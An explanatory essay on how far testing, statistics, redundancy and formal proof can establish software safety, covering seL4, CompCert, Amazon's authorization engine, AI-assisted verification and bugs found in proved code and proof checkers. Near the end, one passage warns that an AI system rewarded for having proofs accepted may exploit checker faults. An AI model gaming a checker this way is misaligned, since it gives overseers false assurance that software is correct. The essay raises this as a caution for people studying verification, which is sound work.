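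*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model relies on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from a formula that does not use that distribution. It also matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well.

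Fleet size matters much more. In a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant accepts the arithmetic but asks why RAND assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years.

But a fleet of that size is already carrying the public. If its death rate equals that of human drivers, an average of three people will die during the 275 million miles. Large fleets can therefore collect the evidence, but only after many people have been exposed to the risk. (A later section covers what robotaxi fleets have recorded so far.)

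### What the count assumes

The rule of three is simple because it assumes a great deal about the test.

Test conditions have to match real use. A year of testing with a sound valve would probably not reveal the wrong number format in the faulty tank controller. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for a different environment. For the same reason, miles driven on dry suburban streets are weak evidence of how a car will perform in snow.

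Somebody also has to notice every failure. If the checks catch only half of them, the test has to be twice as long to support the same claim. Crashes are hard to miss, but if a camera reading of the level is wrong by 300 millimetres while the tank is half full, it does no damage and may go unnoticed without a second measurement.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the program fails once during a test and the engineers leave it unchanged, they can continue the test, since about 4.7/*r* hours with one failure support the same claim as 3/*r* hours with none. If they fix the bug, they have a new program. Reliability growth models usually assume that the fix works, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a safety-critical program worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix from operation alone except to run the new version for a long time.

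Routine updates cause the same problem. The 100,000 cars in the mailing-list example drive about 52 million miles a month. If their maker updates the software every month and the count restarts each time, no version comes near 275 million miles. A month without a death supports only the claim that the current version kills fewer than 5.8 people per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

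Restarting from zero is often too strict, because correcting a spelling mistake on the dashboard should not erase a year of evidence about the brakes. But to keep counting the miles driven before a change, engineers must show from the structure of the software that the change could not have affected the brakes. They can often do this for conventional programs with well-separated parts. It is harder for a neural network, because retraining can change millions of its numbers at once and so alter its answers to pictures unrelated to the update.

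### Starting with a belief

Before testing a new flight controller, its developers already have some evidence about its reliability, because they have built others, reviewed the code and perhaps proved parts of it correct. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. It represents what somebody believes about the failure rate before testing as a probability distribution, called the prior, and revises it as test results arrive.

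Littlewood and Strigini first worked out the case of an observer who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, that observer's probability of another *t* hours without one is

*P* = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

When *t* = *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. A year of testing without failure gives even odds that the next year will also be free of failure, and even odds of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

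An observer who starts out more confident in the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that prior belief. In one of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must have already given it a 46 percent chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

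A company's record is also weaker support than it seems. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 92 percent, and the remaining 8 percent chance of missing the target is far too high for a flight controller.

A more promising approach starts from the possibility that the program has no faults. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice, debugging and proof are evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate. Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others have combined such beliefs with operating records, assuming the worst about everything the assessors do not know.

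The gain can be large. Let *q* be the prior probability that the program never fails, and let *x* be the probability that it passes the test if it does contain a fault. After it passes, the probability that it survives another period of the same length is

*P* = (*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*<sup>2</sup>) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*)

Since *x* is unknown, the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest *P*. A very faulty program would have failed the test, and one with an extremely rare fault would probably survive the next period too, so the worst case lies in between. For *q* = 0.9, the worst case is *x* ≈ 0.49, where *P* ≈ 97 percent. For *q* = 0.5, *P* is 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for the observer who began in ignorance. If the next period is ten times as long as the test, a *q* of 0.9 still gives about 93 percent.

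These figures are only as reliable as the value chosen for *q*. A proof does not cover the trusted base, so it justifies a high value less well than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and without that evidence a value of 0.9 is partly a guess.

The method helps much less with learned components. If a perfect network for a real-world task is as unlikely as Bensalem and colleagues think, *q* is close to zero and the gain disappears. Assessors could instead start from a belief that the network makes errors extremely rarely, but they would then need evidence for that belief.

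### Why two programs are not twice as safe

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing spares. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give.

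Butler and Finelli showed why it is tempting to assume that versions fail independently. Suppose that each of three versions fails with probability *p* = 10<sup>−6</sup> per run, and that the system fails when at least two do. Under independence, the probability of system failure is about 3*p*<sup>2</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per run. At one run per second, this is about 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. Engineers could apparently establish this rate by running each version for a few weeks, whereas testing it directly would take 30,000 years.

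*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification that had been debugged in an earlier experiment. The program read simulated radar echoes and determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

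The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

Some pairs were much worse than average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. A backup system that failed only when both versions did would have failed as often as version 8 alone.

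The programmers had not copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding. Littlewood and Strigini add that several versions tend to be more reliable than one, but by much less than if they failed independently.

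If the versions do not fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities guarantees nothing. In Butler and Finelli's example, the system's hourly failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1 percent. Engineers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which for a target of 10<sup>−9</sup> takes as long as testing the whole system. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will most likely not reveal it. No feasible experiment can therefore confirm independence at the level an airliner needs, although an experiment can refute it.

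### Two networks behind one window

Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same input even if the teams share no habits or textbooks, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose that the tank's owner installs two separately trained networks behind the same window, which is foggy 1 percent of the time. Each network errs on half of its pictures when the window is foggy and on one in 10,000 when it is clear, and within each condition the two networks' errors are independent. Each network errs on about 0.5 percent of all pictures, so if their errors were also independent overall, both would err on about one picture in 38,000. Instead, both err on one in 400, almost a hundred times as often, because fog raises both error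 rates at the same time.

Networks trained on the same pictures may also share gaps in what they have learned. A float on a rod would complement the camera better than a second network would, because fog on the window does not affect the float.

The same caution applies to programs that language models write. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that these models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. The lower cost removes an old objection to the method, but versions from a single model may share the same mistakes.

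Engineers can at least detect strong dependence between networks, because networks err often. If two of them err together on one picture in 400, a sample of 1,200 labelled pictures has a 95 percent chance of containing a shared error. Showing that they err together less than once in a billion pictures would take three billion labelled pictures with no shared errors.

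## What large proof projects proved, and at what cost

Nobody can test a flight controller for three billion hours, but a proof covers every input at once. Researchers have tried to prove operating systems correct since the 1970s. One early team, at the University of California, Los Angeles, finished about a fifth of its proofs in five person-years. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a correctness proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The team believed this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

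A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among all other programs and keeps them from interfering with each other, so one bug in the kernel can make any of them fail. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves as much work as possible to ordinary programs, including the drivers that operate devices. It consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written for one type of processor.

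### What the seL4 theorem means

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification, meaning that the code does only what the specification allows.

The tank controller that averages its last ten readings shows how such a proof works. Its specification can keep a list of the ten readings and require CLOSE when their sum is at least 20,000. A fast program would avoid adding ten numbers every time by storing a running total along with the readings, which it would keep in a block of ten places. When a new reading arrives, it subtracts the oldest reading from the total, adds the new one and overwrites the oldest with the new.

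The proof connects the program to the specification through a relation that holds when the block contains the same readings as the list and the total is their sum. If the relation holds before a new reading, it still holds afterwards, and the program issues the command that the specification requires. The program therefore agrees with the specification for any sequence of readings, however long.

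Klein and colleagues proved the same kind of statement for every request, interrupt and memory fault that the kernel handles. Let *R* relate states *s* of the C program to states *σ* of the specification. Whenever *R*(*s*, *σ*) holds and the program can move from *s* to *s*′, the specification must allow a move from *σ* to some *σ*′ for which *R*(*s*′, *σ*′) holds.

They did this in two stages, using three descriptions of the kernel:

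- The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, describes the effect of each request but not how the kernel achieves it.
- The executable specification, 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated it from a prototype that the developers had written in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code is a version that the developers wrote by hand for speed.

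The proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one took 110,000 lines, and the proof that the C code refines the executable specification took another 55,000. Together, they show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid memory address and always finishes handling a request. The proof doesn't restrict what other programs do, so these guarantees hold even when a program is malicious. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code now has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is easier to check because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the code's length when written in the same notation.

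Later work reduced the risk of a wrong specification by proving security properties of it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof of integrity, meaning that programs can change only the data they have permission to change. Confidentiality, meaning that programs cannot learn each other's secrets, was harder to prove because when a specification leaves a choice between two results, the code can meet it even if a secret determines which one the code produces. The team spent about ten months removing such choices.

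Another extension covers the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. An automatic tool checks that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code requires, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on processors that the tool supports.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's remaining assumptions. The proofs assume that the assembly code, now about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct, though people have reviewed it. They also leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code, which starts the kernel. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the proofs therefore covered 7,500 of the original kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

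The hardware has to work as described and stay within its operating conditions. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver for one could overwrite the kernel. Engineers must verify these drivers or do without the devices.

Timing needs separate evidence. The confidentiality proof does not rule out one program learning a secret from how long another takes. For control systems, it matters more how long the kernel may take to respond to an interrupt. In 2014, a separate analysis of the binary gave a safe upper limit of 481 microseconds for this delay, while the longest observed was 95 microseconds. Either is negligible for a tank controller that acts ten times a second, but some control systems need faster responses.

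seL4 presents the list as a strength, because people can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines. That is a fair argument, but some of the assumptions concern the devices attached to the kernel, so engineers have to check them again for each product.

### Twenty-seven person-years of proof

Klein and colleagues counted or estimated the work up to 2014.

| Work | Person-years |
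|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof of a faster path for messages between programs | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Binary verification | 2 |

The proofs took about 27 person-years, twelve times as long as the kernel. Much of that work went into tools that others can reuse. The team predicted that a similar correctness proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

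More than 150 invariants took up 80 percent of the work on the proof from the abstract to the executable specification. One invariant is that the links in certain lists always point back to the right neighbour. The team had to show that every operation in the kernel preserves this property, even operations that have nothing to do with the lists.

The proof also revealed 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor family had revealed before the code's verification began in earnest. Most were simple mistakes. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

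The developers had also designed the kernel to make proof easier. It runs on a single processor core, ignores interrupts most of the time and avoids several common features of C. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a proof for a multicore version as work in progress.

### When the program changes

The effort needed to update a proof depends more on how many invariants a change affects than on how many lines it alters. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to verify. Local optimisations took similarly little effort.

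Adding reply capabilities took far more work. A capability is a token that gives a program permission to do something, and a reply capability permits one answer to one message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Before this change, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under strict conditions, and many invariants depended on those conditions. The change affected less than 5 percent of the code, but Klein and colleagues needed about a person-year to repair the proof, or 17 percent of the original effort.

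De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this problem in 1979. As Donaldson recalls, they saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. The seL4 record only partly supports them, since most updates took much less work than the first proof. By 2014 the team had kept the proofs up to date for years, and the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, which a computer rechecked after every change. But developers tried new ideas in a separate, unverified version, and the fastest verified message-passing code was about 20 percent slower than the fastest unverified code.

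CompCert, a C compiler by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, has a similar theorem. If CompCert translates a program successfully, the translated program behaves only in ways that the original allows. Donaldson gives its size as 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the programming languages involved and 32,000 are proof. CompCert therefore has about five lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 19 for seL4. The theorem depends on correct definitions of C and the processor's assembly language, and it doesn't cover the final translation into machine code, which other tools perform. Testers have found bugs outside the proved parts, which the next section covers.

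### Amazon's authorization engine

The most informative case for software that keeps changing is the Amazon Web Services program that grants or denies access to data, making more than a billion decisions per second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2025) explain that after about a decade of use, engineers found it increasingly hard to change the program without risking a mistake. The team built a verified replacement over four years.

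The top level of the specification takes three lines. If any of the customer's rules denies a request, the request is denied. Otherwise, if a rule allows it, it is allowed. If no rule applies, it is denied. The hard part was establishing exactly when the old program applied a rule, because customers relied on its existing behaviour.

The team wrote the new engine in Dafny, with 2,751 lines of program and 11,570 of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe the Java libraries that the engine calls, and the proof depends on these descriptions being right. The team also wrote its own compiler from Dafny to Java, which produces code that engineers who didn't know Dafny could read and review. Specification, programming and proof took only a third of the effort, compilation took another third, and testing took the rest.

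The testing was necessary because no proof could show that the specification matched the old engine. During 2023 the new engine processed copies of real requests alongside the old one. The team found unusual cases that the specification had missed, and went through eight versions before the two engines agreed on 10<sup>15</sup> requests.

By the rule of three, that many agreements support a claim of fewer than three disagreements per 10<sup>15</sup> requests, if future requests resemble the sample. At a billion requests per second, there could still be a disagreement about every four days. But the proof rules out even rare differences between the Dafny program and its specification, so doubt remains only about the specification, the compiler and the libraries.

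Amazon put the engine into service in early 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as its predecessor. Chakarov and colleagues say they have since changed it quickly and with confidence. However, fragile solver-based proofs also delayed releases on this project. Automation spares engineers much of the manual repair that seL4 needed, but it makes it harder to predict how much work a small edit will take.

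### From a kernel to a plant

A verified kernel helps most when it separates a small critical program from everything else. Suppose the tank controller shares a computer with a program that displays the level on a web page. If engineers configure seL4 correctly and its assumptions hold, an intruder who takes over the web program cannot alter the controller's memory. The engineers can then prove the four-line controller correct and leave the web program unproved.

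They would still need evidence about the drivers, the sensor and the valve. The seL4, CompCert and Amazon projects show that experts can verify several thousand lines of important code if the specification is clear and fairly stable, but none of these projects verified a whole plant or vehicle.

Size alone makes such a project daunting. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs in which proof length appeared to grow with the square of the statement's length. If that pattern continues, a statement ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long. These projects also started from a clear specification or could reconstruct one, but nobody has written a complete mathematical definition of safe driving for a car.

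### What AI has changed since late 2025

Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. Donaldson noticed a sharp improvement with the leading models of late 2025. A model can generate many attempts and the proof checker rejects the bad ones, so the model's mistakes waste little more than time.

Donaldson had never used Lean before, yet with AI help he quickly completed a sizeable proof in it about the random generation of data. This is one expert's experience, not a measurement of cost. He expects AI to lower some barriers to verification much more than others:

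- Writing long proofs becomes far easier. There is also growing evidence that models can repair proofs after a program changes. If they can do so largely automatically, the 1979 objection about modified programs loses much of its force.
- Connecting verification tools to real programming languages becomes cheaper, at least for prototypes. Whether AI also helps to produce tools that last is still unclear.
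- Beginners can do useful work sooner, though Donaldson suspects that fewer people will acquire deep expertise.
- Fully automatic verification changes least, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states a system has. It may help with fragile proofs by adjusting them until they pass again.

Errors in specifications remain, and they matter more when a model writes both the specification and the proof. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong, using 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with a known repair and hidden tests. AI agents wrote a formal specification and a verified solution for each report.

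One report was about a plotting program that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's frame to enclose every point and touch the outermost point on each side. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous frame.

Ma and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, to repair the bugs with different kinds of help. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

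| Help that the model received | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None beyond the bug report and code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the faulty code | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Writing its own specification did not help the model, even though it could nearly always prove its program correct against that specification. In a separate test, only 56 percent of the model's specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually described part of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest.

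The tests were also too weak. AI auditors looked for inputs on which repairs that had passed the tests behaved differently from the known solution, and found them for almost a third of these repairs. This lowered the success rate from 85.0 to 58.2 percent. Some of the differences may concern behaviour that the bug report did not specify, so not all of them are necessarily bugs.

Correct specifications probably do help a model, but the ones tested here were unusually good. The agents that wrote them had seen the known repairs, so they could settle questions that the bug reports left open. The tasks were also small, with an average repair of 14 lines. The proofs assume that short descriptions of the surrounding code are accurate, and language models judged whether the verified program matched the Python repair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the whole chain is not a proof. They measured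 success rates and not labour, so their results do not show how many person-years AI would save on a project like seL4.

Larger trials are only beginning. In May 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do much of the work. ARIA argued in the call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL recently started Keystone, one of the funded projects. They plan to verify the software that runs large language models for many users at once, where a bug could expose one customer's data to another.

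Keystone has an unusually clear specification for such a large system. A language model computes its next word, or part of a word, by applying a fixed mathematical function to the preceding text and the numbers set in training. The team hopes to prove that software heavily optimised for speed computes exactly this function. Such a proof would remove one source of error from a learned component, but the function could still give a wrong answer.

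## Bugs found in software that had been proved correct

If a proof is valid and everything it assumes is true, the program cannot violate its specification. Researchers have nevertheless found many bugs in software that came with machine-checked proofs. The bugs were in four places:

- **Unproved neighbouring code**, which is part of the same product but which no theorem covers.
- **The specification**, which may be wrong or incomplete.
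- **The trusted base**, such as the compiler, the runtime library and the verification tools.
- **The proof checker**, which also belongs to the trusted base but deserves separate treatment, because a fault there can undermine every proof it accepts.

### Code next to the proof

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its variables. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug.

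Testing compilers with Csmith works only if each test program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined and lets the compiler choose among several results for another 52. Much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code is there to avoid these cases.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others incorrectly without reporting an error.

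Csmith also found bugs in CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. Six wrong translations came from its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. In one of them, CompCert treated −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which the proof does cover, although it found some in the middle stage of all the other compilers. This stage rearranges programs to make them faster. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong translation in the version under development in early 2011.

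Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that each keep copies of the same data on several servers. The hard part is the protocol, the rules that keep the servers consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. The researchers read the code and specifications, used a fuzzer that duplicated network messages and interrupted disk writes, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

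"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs across three systems, Verdi, Chapar and IronFleet. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and nine of those could make servers crash or hang. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. It also assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, although the network may deliver it in several. Chapar accepted the same update twice, which could replace a newer value with an older one. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no bugs in this layer.

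One of the 11 bugs, in Verdi, is harder to classify. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of memory for nested function calls. The crash happened in code that Rocq had generated from the proved program. The theorem covered the program's answers but not its memory use.

None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. In a year of bug reports for four unproved systems in real use, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are larger and have many more users. But they give a good reason to expect fewer bugs in proved code, which can violate its specification only if a programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the verifier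 happens to hide it.

A search for bugs in April 2026 had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger gave a Claude agent the code without the theorems and documentation, so that the proofs would not lead the agent to give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 test files based on known attacks on zlib.

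It found no memory faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, in lean-zip's own code. It did crash the program with archive files that listed an enormous size. The archive reader, which had no theorems, tried to reserve that much memory without checking whether the size was real. The proofs do not fully explain the absence of memory faults, because Lean prevents most of them in any program written in it, and the unproved archive reader had none either.

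### Errors in specifications

Csmith also revealed that CompCert's proof relied on an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted the size limit on a number inside one instruction, so CompCert generated instructions that the processor cannot represent when a program had very large amounts of local data. The assembler, the tool that turns instructions into machine code, rejected them, so the error did no harm.

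IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable its protection against duplicates. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since applications could filter out duplicates themselves, but they added a comment to the code. Both positions are reasonable, but a customer would have been wrong to assume that the proof covered duplicates.

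Libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen advertised as formally verified, was the subject of a dispute in 2026. In November 2025, the engineer Filippo Valsorda had reported that libcrux generated different keys from the same starting value on different computers. The fault was in unproved fallback code for processors that lack certain instructions.

The main critic was Symbolic Software, which has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells security services and has its own implementation of one of the algorithms in libcrux. In early February 2026 it reported further bugs in Cryspen's libraries. One library omitted a check that its standard requires and used a message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so numbers meant for a single use would repeat. Symbolic Software conceded that formal verification is not designed to catch such bugs.

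According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Cryspen blocked the critic's account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. Symbolic Software also quotes Cryspen's published reply: "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

Five days later, Symbolic Software (2026) published two findings about libcrux's version of ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures, and added a third two days later. The first two were places where the running code departed from the official standard, including a security check that never took effect. Cryspen had fixed both by early March. The third was a wrong specification of certain processor instructions, which made some of the proof's assumptions logically false. Anything can be proved from a logically false assumption, so proofs that depend on these guarantee nothing.

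The critic's final list had 13 bugs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a commentator's blog post, places nine in unproved code and four in the verified part. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* describes errors among the four. One specification contained a wrong constant copied from elsewhere, and another left out an encryption step. One proof contained the claim that 12-bit numbers always fit within the range of a single bit.

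Whether these count as bugs "in the verified code" depends partly on how that phrase is defined, because code can match a wrong specification perfectly. But customers want the standard algorithm, and a proof about a different one does not assure them that they have it. Cryspen has accepted part of the criticism. Its co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan told The Register, in a remark quoted by flyingpenguin, that "we did not do great with these advisories". In the security policy in *libcrux 0.0.4*, Cryspen promises a public advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026.

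*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) looked for specification errors on a larger scale in bounded model checking, which examines every run of a program up to a chosen number of passes through each loop. Engineers write a short harness that calls one function, restricts its inputs and states what must be true of the result. The researchers collected 2,005 harnesses and related files from 24 open-source projects. A language model flagged suspicious specifications, and one of the researchers reviewed them.

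They confirmed errors in 35 harnesses from ten projects. Eight were supposed to compare data with an earlier copy but compared the data with itself. In three, the author had typed the symbol that assigns a value instead of the one that tests for equality. Another eight restricted the inputs wrongly. One author, for example, wanted to exclude two addresses and wrote the equivalent of "the level is not 0 or the level is not 4,095". This is true of every level, and the way the harness used it left no inputs to check.

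When the researchers ran all 2,005, the tools reported no violated properties, so the results gave no sign that any harnesses were faulty. The 35 are less than 2 percent of the total, but this is a minimum because nobody checked for errors that the model missed.

Engineers can find some of these errors by breaking the program on purpose. If it still passes verification, the specification does not cover what they broke. A tool by Fonseca and colleagues automates this by disabling random pieces of code. It rediscovered IronFleet's missing rule about duplicates, after an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another.

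### Runtime libraries, compilers and tools

The lean-zip search found one serious memory fault, but it was in Lean's runtime library. When a program requests memory, the library adds a few bytes for its own records. If the request is extremely large, the sum is too big for the number format and wraps around to a small number, much as the faulty tank controller turned 2,048 into −2,048. The program then receives a tiny block of memory and writes far past its end. According to kirancodes.me, the fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. No proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because every such proof assumes that the runtime library is correct.

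Three of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in verification tools. IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed at the start. The tool that managed the verification did not detect the crash and reported success, even for programs that were plainly wrong. In another case, interrupting the verifier produced a message that the files had passed. None of the three bugs was in the core that handles proof reasoning.

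In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported a mismatch in Lean's function for extracting part of a text. For certain extreme inputs, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returns the whole original. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how somebody could use this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, while Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines.

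The false proof used an optional shortcut that runs compiled code and takes its result as true, which means trusting the compiler as well. The proof checker was not at fault. Lean lists the shortcut among the proof's assumptions, so a careful reader can see it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that a recent verification of cryptographic code at Microsoft also depends on the shortcut.

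### Faults in proof checkers

A proof checker is unsound if it accepts a proof of a false statement. A person can use that false statement to derive any other statement, including that a given program is safe.

AI systems have made such faults easier to find. Early in 2026, searches with Claude revealed several in Rocq, which checked the proofs of CompCert, Verdi and Chapar. In July, Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's checker could accept a proof of a false statement. According to Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit this only with a malicious program running in the same process as the checker, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was not affected.

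The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have long suspected that this is true, but nobody has proved it. Lean accepted the disproof and listed no unusual assumptions.

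Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the checker, and Lean's developers wrote a fix the same day, according to the timeline in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026). The checker had failed to examine some parts of a complicated kind of data definition, so it could accept a value of one type as a value of another, and this time comparator did not protect against the fault.

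Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, did not have this fault. Kumar exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda at the same time (Lean, 2026). Somebody else had already reported that bug, and Nanoda's developers had fixed it shortly before.

Lean's developers then examined the checker more closely and fixed three more soundness faults in the version of 10 August (Lean, 2026). One was in the system that manages separate files, and another also affected comparator. The developers also fixed another possible fault and added several precautionary checks.

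These faults give little reason to doubt older proofs by honest people. The Collatz disproof needed a carefully constructed deception, which nobody is likely to write by accident. People can also run old proofs through the repaired checker, usually with little effort. The danger is greater if an AI system writes the proof and developers reward it for getting the proof accepted, because the system may find and use a fault without anyone intending it to.

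### Would a second checker help?

Philipp, a researcher at the German company secunet, proposes to check every result twice. Tools such as Dafny accept a program when an automatic solver reports that no counterexample exists. That report doesn't show how the solver reached its answer, so Philipp's system requires the solver to produce a certificate, a list of small steps that lead to the answer. The system accepts the answer only if separate programs confirm the steps.

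AI agents wrote two checkers for most kinds of certificate. One is code that Isabelle generated from a proved definition, and the other is a faster program with its own proof. The verifier had sent 3,726 queries to its solver for 20 small and large programs. Both checkers confirmed 3,710 of the answers, and a single separate tool confirmed the other 16. Checking the answers took about as long as the original verification. The programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the success rate may be lower for other people's code.

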